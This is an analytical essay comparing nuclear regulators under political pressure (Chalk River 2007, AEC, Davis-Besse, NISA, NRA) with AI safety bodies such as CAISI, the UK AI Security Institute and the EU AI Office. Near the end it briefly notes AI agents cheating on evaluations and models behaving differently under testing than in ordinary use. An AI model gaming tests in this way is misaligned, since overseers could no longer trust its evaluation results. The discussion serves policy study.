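Karen Gulenchyn, a nuclear medicine specialist who advised the health minister, and her colleagues estimated that delaying about 10 percent of the postponed tests put patients at risk of serious harm, according to her testimony in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #13 for Natural Resources*. Delaying another 50 percent could mean later treatment or unnecessary suffering, and the remaining 40 percent could safely wait. The shortage was very uneven, with some large hospitals working almost normally while Saskatchewan had virtually no isotopes, according to the Ad Hoc Health Experts Working Group on Medical Isotopes' *Lessons learned from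 the shutdown of the Chalk River reactor* (2008).

Keen told MPs that the commission could decide in about a week once it had a complete safety case. AECL had promised the information by 13 December. If everything had gone well, the CNSC could have approved a restart around 20 December, and hospitals would have had isotopes about two days later. The regulator's route was therefore only a few days slower than Parliament's, but those days mattered to some patients. Gulenchyn expected shortages to become unmanageable by about 19 December.

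The supply was fragile because it depended on one old reactor. AECL had planned to have two replacements by the end of 2000, but neither was producing isotopes in 2007. NRU shut down unexpectedly in May 2009 and needed about 15 months of repairs, so overruling the CNSC had secured the supply for less than a year and a half.

### Parliament's order and Keen's dismissal

On Saturday 8 December Gary Lunn, the Minister of Natural Resources, telephoned Keen and asked her to hold an immediate hearing to approve a restart. She thought he was telling the commission what to decide. Two days later the cabinet drew up a directive requiring the CNSC to consider patients who depended on isotopes. The directive reached Keen on the morning of 11 December, and that afternoon the government introduced a bill to let AECL restart the reactor despite its licence.

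The House of Commons passed the bill that day and the Senate passed it the next. The Act covered only this reactor and the missing connections, and it required AECL to satisfy itself that the reactor was safe to run. Keen objected that this made the company its own regulator. AECL connected one pump on 14 December, restarted the reactor on 16 December and connected the second pump on 1 February.

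Keen accepted Parliament's right to choose between the two risks. Sheila Fraser, Canada's auditor general, also thought such a choice was proper for Parliament to make. The Act was legitimate by Carpenter's standard, under which statutes define the public interest. Lunn's telephone call is harder to defend, because he made it before the law had changed.

The cabinet dismissed Keen as president on the night of 15 January 2008, the day before she was due to testify to a committee. Lunn argued that she could have resolved the crisis without an Act of Parliament. Bradley Trost, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the CNSC's statute required it to prevent unreasonable risks to health and gave it emergency powers. Keen replied that isotope supply had never been part of its mandate. The general wording favours her, since it covers risks "associated with" producing and using nuclear materials, whereas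 patients were suffering from a lack of them. Her answer was weaker on the emergency power, which was broader.

Keen challenged her dismissal and lost. In the Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009), Justice Roger Hughes found that the government needed a reason to remove her as a commissioner, a post she held "during good behaviour", but not as president, a post she held "at pleasure". To remove her as president, it only had to give her notice and consider her reply, which it had done. Hughes added that the process would have been unfair if she had held the presidency during good behaviour. Keen's lawyers had also cited the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but he found nothing in it about a president's tenure.

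### Six cases compared

The table sets Canada beside the American and Japanese cases.

| Case | Channels | Who pressed | How visible | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1946–1974 | Mandate, information | Its own commissioners, Congress's Joint Committee, reactor companies | The mandate was public; the AEC often hid experts' doubts | Permits came before answers to safety questions; Congress split the agency |
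| NRC at Davis-Besse, 2001 | Mandate, information, after an earlier threat to its money | The plant's owner | Mostly hidden; nobody took minutes at the main meeting | The plant ran about six weeks longer; workers then found severe corrosion |
| NISA, 2001–2012 | Mandate, appointments, information | METI and the utilities | Mostly hidden | Weak rules on tsunamis and blackouts; three meltdowns in 2011 |
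| NRA, since 2012 | Mandate, deadlines, information | The cabinet, METI, utilities | Mixed: public votes, but some meetings without minutes | Longer reactor lives and a relaxed deadline, but also a refusal and long shutdowns |
| Canada, 2007–2008 | Information, mandate, appointments, bypass | The minister, the cabinet, then Parliament; AECL | Mostly open, apart from the minister's call | Isotopes within a week; the president lost her post; no accident |
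| United States, since 2025 | Mandate, appointments, money, deadlines, review, bypass | The president, his staff and DOE | The orders are public; draft rules and many votes no longer are | Faster licensing; the effect on safety is unknown |

The operator's control of information mattered in the first five cases, even though their laws were very different. AECL's assurances about the upgrades misled a regulator with no promotional mandate, much as Chubu Electric's earthquake data misled the NRA.

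### Does separation remove pressure?

Separating a regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power does not protect it from pressure. The NRC, the NRA and the CNSC were all separate in this way, and pressure still reached them through budgets, cabinets, presidents or the companies they regulated. The NRC since 2025 is the clearest example, because the president has used six of the seven channels of pressure on an agency that Congress created to be independent.

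The cases better support a narrower claim, that separation makes pressure easier to resist. The NRA barred fuel movements at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa for more than two years, and the CNSC did not give way to Lunn. The AEC and NISA seldom held out so long against projects that their own superiors wanted. Both patterns have exceptions. The Japanese ministry that promoted nuclear power shut a TEPCO reactor for a year in 2002, and the NRC gave way at Davis-Besse without an order from any politician.

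Political scientists have studied the same gap between law and practice in other industries. Fabrizio Gilardi built an index of formal independence from five groups of legal provisions: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control of money and staff, and its powers. Each group gets a score from 0 to 1, and the index is their average. He found that European governments tended to give more independence to regulators of markets such as telecommunications than to regulators of matters such as food safety and the environment. One explanation is that investors in a telephone network want assurance that the next government won't change the rules, so politicians who want the investment have a reason to give up some control over the regulator.

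An average can hide the provision that matters most. Suppose a regulator scores 1 on four groups and 0 on the status of its head:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.8

Canada's nuclear regulator looked very independent. Its commissioners had security of tenure and the powers of a court of record, but a minister could still dismiss its president.

In *De facto independence after delegation*, Martino Maggetti compared western European regulators' formal independence with their independence in practice. His evidence for the latter included how often politicians and companies influenced an agency's work and whether staff moved between the agency and the industry. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age and its links with foreign regulators helped to explain the difference between the two.

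The nuclear cases support his view. NRC officials at Davis-Besse worked for commissioners with for-cause protection, but they still dropped the shutdown order. Keen held out even though she could lose the presidency at any time. She also had the kind of foreign support that Maggetti thought important. On the day of the vote, she told MPs that the NRC's chairman agreed with her about requiring both pumps. That support may have strengthened her resolve, but she still lost her job. Formal protection probably matters most for those who succeed a regulator like Keen after seeing her removed.

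### Is hidden pressure worse?

NISA's private dealings with the utilities over tsunamis and blackouts are the best evidence for this claim. The AEC's secrecy about the Fermi reactor also supports it. So does Davis-Besse, where staff might have found it harder to explain dropping the order if they had been required to publish their reasons.

Canada's dispute shows how openness can limit the damage. MPs questioned the regulator and the company on the same evening, and both had to defend their numbers. Parliament allowed the exception for only 120 days. Claude DeBellefeuille of the Bloc Québécois voted for the restart but later told Lunn she had never doubted Keen's competence, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #9 for Natural Resources*.

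The AEC's mandate is evidence against the claim, because it was in a published statute and probably influenced more decisions than any private telephone call. Trump's orders are also public, and they affect every new reactor in the country, whereas the Davis-Besse case involved one plant.

Open pressure can also have hidden effects. If a later official avoids a difficult ruling because of what happened to Keen, nobody will find a record of it. Keen said her supporters phoned her at home or wrote to her private address instead of contacting her from their offices. Fraser had said the dismissal sent a chill through the public service, though she told the committee that time would show how governments would treat regulators.

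The comparison is also biased, because researchers usually learn of private pressure only when something goes wrong and an inquiry obtains the documents. They seldom learn of private pressure that a regulator ignored. The cases show that mistakes made in the open are easier to correct, but not that private pressure is generally more harmful.

### Does reform need a disaster?

These cases fit the claim. The largest changes in Japan followed Fukushima, and the NRC made many changes after Three Mile Island. In Canada, a scandal without an accident led the CNSC to promise clearer licences and a procedure for urgent requests.

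The American reform of 1974 does not fit well with the claim that reform follows an accident or scandal. Congress split the AEC without a serious civilian accident, and one of its main reasons was to reorganise energy research. The core cooling hearings had already embarrassed the AEC, so a defender of the claim could call them a scandal. But if every embarrassment counts as a scandal, almost any reform will follow one, and hardly any case could show the claim to be wrong.

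Most of the reforms that tightened regulation followed an accident or a scandal, with 1974 as the main exception. Reforms meant to speed up or lighten regulation had other causes. Complaints about cost prompted the NRC's new inspection system after 1998, and Japan extended reactor lives in 2023 partly because fuel was expensive. We would expect this pattern if regulation costs companies money every year and accidents are rare. Companies can complain about a fee as soon as they receive the bill, but the people a stricter rule would protect usually don't know that it would protect them.

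### Do deadlines reduce safety?

A deadline's effect on safety depends on who has to meet it. The inspection date at Davis-Besse, the due date for TEPCO's final earthquake report and Japan's time limit for counter-terrorism buildings all applied to companies, and in each case the regulator eventually allowed more time. Holding the companies to those dates would probably have made their plants safer.

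Two episodes suggest that a deadline for the regulator can push officials to accept weaker evidence, though neither caused an accident. When the AEC approved the Fermi reactor, its chairman had already announced that he would attend the ground-breaking a week later. DOE cut its safety rules while it was trying to start three reactors by 4 July 2026. But the NRC's fast license renewal at Robinson suggests that a time limit can be harmless when the reviewers know the plant well.

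Canada's deadline was set by the decay of the isotopes, not by politicians. The CNSC could have met it more easily if it had prepared a way to approve temporary operation with one pump. A regulator that prepares for urgent decisions has less reason to choose between a hurried approval and a refusal to act. None of the six cases yet shows what happens when a fixed time limit expires while a serious safety question about a new reactor is still open.

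### How far six cases can go

The table has six rows but covers only three countries. Japan designed the NRA to correct NISA's faults, and the NRC largely inherited its staff and rules from the AEC. A habit that appears in both the AEC and the early NRC may therefore be one piece of evidence counted twice.

Researchers also tend to choose regulators that failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of the world's 100 regulators face strong pressure, and that 10 percent of regulators fail whether they face it or not. Then

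90 × 0.1 = 9 failures with pressure

10 × 0.1 = 1 failure without it

Anyone who studied only the ten failures would find pressure in nine of them, even though pressure had caused none. To measure its effect, researchers would also need to study the 81 regulators that faced pressure and did not fail, but few people write inquiries about those. Canada's 2007 dispute helps a little, but it became famous because the regulator lost. If a minister calls a regulator, is refused and gives up, the parliamentary record will rarely mention it.

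Accidents are too rare to settle these questions, and nobody can list the accidents that regulators have prevented. NRU had run for well over a year without the earthquake-proof power supply that its regulator thought it had, and no severe earthquake struck. Without an earthquake, the restart would have looked safe even if Keen's worst estimate had been right. If the CNSC had kept the reactor shut and a large earthquake had then struck, people would have called her prudent, although the earthquake would not have changed the risk she faced in December.

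Comparisons within a single case are more informative because they hold much of the background constant. The NRA refused utilities more time in 2019 and granted it in 2026, under the same kind of rule and with the same legal independence, so something else must have changed. At Davis-Besse, the regulator's staff drafted a shutdown order, then dropped it after the company made a counter-offer. That sequence is much better evidence of what pressure did than the corrosion workers found later.

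## AI bodies that must serve both safety and competitiveness

Governments have given some AI bodies a mix of aims like the AEC's, but most of these bodies have far less power than a nuclear regulator. The American and British centres that test advanced AI models cannot block or halt them. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can order a developer to withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval to release one. The American centre has already come under pressure through most of the channels found in the nuclear cases.

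### Which of them can stop a model

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

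NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's official duties. The centre is "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI. Its staff help companies write voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and run unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also assess how the United States is doing in international competition, try to secure American dominance of international standards, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

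The people at CAISI who look for dangers in American models must also argue against "unnecessary" foreign rules on them. This is not quite a dual mandate, because CAISI doesn't regulate anyone. But "unnecessary" is as open to interpretation as "unnecessarily" is in the ADVANCE Act.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the centre test their models before public release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. A company can still release its model regardless of the results.

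Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 keeps the system voluntary (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners". The order states that nothing in the section on this process authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

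Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also want the AI industry to grow. It tests models and researches how to make them safer. No statute lets it demand access to a model or block its release, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart.

The EU's AI Office has real enforcement powers behind it. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require safety measures, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15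 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The office also comes closest to having a dual mandate. It belongs to the Commission department responsible for digital technology, and when the Commission organised the office in 2024, it put units for safety and compliance beside units for research and innovation. NISA had a similar place inside METI. One difference is that developers' duties are published in the Act, and developers can challenge Commission decisions in the EU's courts.

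| Body | Safety work | Work for competitiveness | Answers to | Can it refuse or halt a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Voluntary tests and standards | Opposes foreign rules, promotes US standards | Commerce Secretary, and informally the White House | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Voluntary tests and research | None directly, but its department promotes AI | Science and technology secretary | No |
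| AI Office (EU) | Enforces duties on general-purpose models | Supports research, innovation and adoption | European Commission | It cannot refuse one in advance; the Commission can order a withdrawal |

### Since the November elections

By early December 2026 the United States had no new AI regulator. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November but will not take control until January. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a coalition backed by technology companies, wants the new Congress to act.

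Two earlier proposals would let the federal government stop models. In July, a bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu of California proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

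The Senate draft would create a stronger power than any CAISI has now, but by overriding state laws it would make AI regulation depend heavily on the federal official who used that power. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, Congress would also struggle to stop the president from firing that official. If the official held back for strategic reasons, the states would have less room to act themselves.

Trump did create one body, though he announced it a month before the elections. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that its main purpose is to coordinate the government's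 effort to lead in AI, and that Trump did not specify its powers or who would oversee it. In early November the White House said he had formally established the force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

### Pressure on the American centre

The 2025 name change is weak evidence that safety work suffered, though the events of 2026 are more worrying. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The centre took on new duties concerning competition and opposing foreign rules, but it still tested for some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

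In April the centre's director lost his job within days of starting it. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then became acting director while still running the institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The first director's firing may have been unrelated to the centre's findings, but an acting director who also runs NIST has little time to defend them.

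The White House has also become more involved in the centre's daily work. In October a Commerce official said that Lutnick had, six months earlier, invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. The administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

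Some people think the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or hide findings to please the technology industry. The reports rely on unnamed sources. The arrangement does not break a promise of formal independence, because the centre has always answered to a member of the president's cabinet, but this also leaves the centre little protection if the critics are right.

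There is better evidence of pressure on what the centre publishes. Cairncross and other officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out Order 14409, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing reports that the centre had already published more than 40 evaluations, but that is probably the number completed. Some of those evaluations covered unreleased models.

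The halt wasn't total. NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the reported halt. It also lists an August item on the model's successor and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. Publishing assessments of Chinese models while withholding those of American models would serve competition better than safety, since most Americans use American models. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how well a model hacks could help criminals. But officials could publish a grade without the method, much as American road-safety officials publish crash-test results.

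Order 14409 also used the bypass channel by giving the NSA the decision about which models need early review and making NIST one of several agencies to consult. The choice is sensible on technical grounds because the NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than a small standards office, but the public can see much less of what the NSA does. The benchmarks are classified, and in September the White House still had not released the voluntary testing framework it had completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

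Industry may have shortened the review period. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives, according to earlier reports cited in Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Trump said he delayed it because he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

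If the reports are right, the calls are the kind of deliberate industry action that Carpenter and Moss look for as evidence of capture. They don't establish capture, because this was one decision and the president gave his own strategic reason for it. As with the 2025 orders on nuclear power, promotional and strategic pressure both favored the decision.

Money and information are longstanding weaknesses. The centre gets $10 million a year, which cannot buy much expertise in an industry that pays its engineers highly. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong because the government also runs tests, but the companies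 decide whether those tests happen.

The Trump administration prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. Vice President JD Vance praised this approach at the end of September, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, according to *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (IANS, 2026). The administration has not explained how it will check whether companies keep to their voluntary safety pact.

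NIST itself has taken on more promotional work. In August 2026 it joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to accelerate AI innovation, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). The acting head of CAISSI therefore also runs an institute that is helping to speed up AI innovation.

### Britain's new name and Europe's new dates

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on security risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He presented the change as part of a plan to use AI for economic growth. The institute had already been studying many of the same dangers, so the change narrowed its work more than it reversed it. The change was a greater loss for people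 concerned about unfair hiring software than for those concerned about biological weapons.

In Europe, this pressure delayed most of the AI Act's safety duties for companies that sell high-risk AI, such as software for choosing job applicants. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them until December 2027. The deadline for AI built into products such as medical devices moved to August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

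Supporters of the delay had a good practical argument, since the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late. They also wanted to make European companies more competitive. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the amendment openly, so by Carpenter's standard they were entitled to change their minds. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the delay leaves the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place. Still, the delay resembles what happened in Japan, where the authorities relaxed the deadline for anti-terrorism buildings when companies weren't ready.

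### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the nuclear cases, companies usually wanted looser safety rules than the regulator did. In a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company wanted stricter limits than the government did. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the military and military contractors.

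Courts have disagreed about the designations of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

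The Pentagon has a serious argument that a supplier's veto over military operations would be hard to accept, because voters elect the people who control the military but not Anthropic's executives. However, the government could have bought from another supplier without designating Anthropic a risk. The designation gives other developers a commercial reason to drop limits that the government dislikes, even when no regulator requires or forbids those limits.

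The early review of new models could give officials similar leverage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether the government might use the review timetable under Order 14409 to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. A company that can't see the classified threshold for a "covered" model will struggle to tell a safety request from a political one.

### Two arguments from nuclear history

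The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, warns that AI is already making nuclear power more dangerous. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), it argues that the government and the industry use an AI race with China to justify faster reactor licensing and weaker radiation rules. It also objects to companies using generative AI to draft licensing documents. Engineers find hazards partly by working through the safety case themselves, and mistakes can be hard to notice in a fluent draft.

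Trump's order to the NRC and the agency's proposal to drop the ALARA rule both cited AI, but many supporters of nuclear power wanted faster licensing long before chatbots existed. The strength of AI Now's objection to machine-written documents depends on how carefully engineers check them. A good model might find errors that a tired engineer misses, but a company that uses it mainly to save time may also cut the checking.

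Others draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that the precautionary principle, which favours restricting a technology until its makers show it is safe, was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. He called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. On this view, an AI licensing agency would repeat the mistake, since its officials would take the blame for visible accidents but not for medicines left undiscovered because a model was delayed.

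Andreessen is right about the incentive, but his history is poor. The precautionary principle is usually traced to West German environmental policy of the 1970s on problems such as air pollution. Regulation was also only one of several reasons American utilities stopped ordering reactors.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case against licensing that does not depend on reactors. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argue that training a capable model keeps getting cheaper, so a licensing agency would have to watch more and more people. They also argue that licences would help a few large companies keep out rivals.

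The second point is close to Stigler's theory, which fits AI better than it fits reactors. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. He may have been sincere, and a rule that suits a large company can also protect the public. Anyone judging such a proposal should ask which companies could afford to comply.

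Anderljung and colleagues, a group of researchers that included employees of AI companies, reply in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that governments could limit strict rules to the few most capable models. They suggest licensing as one possibility, as in other high-risk industries, and acknowledge the danger of capture. Their answer deals with small developers for a while. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today and that the cost falls to a third every year. After four years it would be

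$100 million ÷ 3⁴ ≈ $1.2 million

An AI regulator that watched only the biggest spenders would miss a model once smaller developers could afford to build it. The NRC never had to deal with thousands of new reactor owners, because American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them.

### Where the comparison holds

An NRC reviewer examining emergency cooling can compare the calculated temperature of the fuel cladding with a limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. AI evaluators have no such numerical limit for how deceptive or how good at hacking a model may be. Officials would therefore have more discretion, and a minister could more easily get the answer he wanted. This makes the nuclear lessons about appointments and mandates more relevant to AI, but it weakens the case for copying the NRC's licensing system.

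AI bodies that must serve both safety and competitiveness resemble the AEC of the 1950s more than the modern NRC. AI officials could say today, as Harold Price did in 1956, that the technology is too unsettled for comprehensive standards. Without such standards, a government can easily put an important programme ahead of its experts' doubts, as the Fermi permit shows.

Speed makes pressure on AI reviewers worse. Vogtle's licence took about four years, which is 7 percent of a 60-year working life. If a model earns most of its money in its first 12 months, a review of only four months uses up

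4 ÷ 12 ≈ 33 percent

of that time. Developers would have a stronger reason than utilities to complain about every extra week, and a better argument that delay does real harm. The strategic argument for speed is also stronger. Faster licensing would have shortened the Vogtle project only modestly, but if two countries' best models are a few months apart, a 90-day wait could matter. That is a reason to take Trump's worry about the American lead more seriously than his claims about the NRC.

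Fast development also has an advantage, because officials who misjudge one model may get another chance with its successor. A company can correct a model in weeks, whereas the NRC spent decades overseeing plants whose designs the AEC had approved.

A reactor stays where its owner built it, so a shutdown order works and a resident inspector can see the equipment. Large AI models also need data centres, which are hard to hide, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone can copy those. Suppose 500 people download a model before the government orders its recall, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of keeping it. The chance that at least one copy survives is

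1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

The NRC's power to shut a running plant has no good equivalent for these models, so the decision before release matters much more. Justice Douglas worried that regulators would find it hard to refuse a license to a half-built reactor. His argument applies more strongly to a published model, which is even harder to take back. The Commission's power to order a recall will work much better against a company that has not published its model.

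Nuclear regulators' dependence on operators for information is the problem that applies most directly to AI regulators. Chubu Electric chose the earthquake simulation it wanted and hid the others. An AI company could run many tests in the same way and show officials only the best results. AI developers also control the records of how they trained a model and what went wrong inside the company.

But outside testers can do something that reactor inspectors can't. They can run the actual product thousands of times without endangering a town. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below

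3 ÷ *n*

After 30,000 clean tests, that limit is one in 10,000. Nobody could learn that much about a reactor so quickly. But at that rate, a model that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times daily. The limit also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem that regulators never had with reactors.

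Repeated testing helps most with failures that are common enough to appear in tests. The chance that a model will help someone cause a mass-casualty attack may be as hard to measure as the chance of a meltdown, and in both cases a few years without an incident would prove little about the risk.
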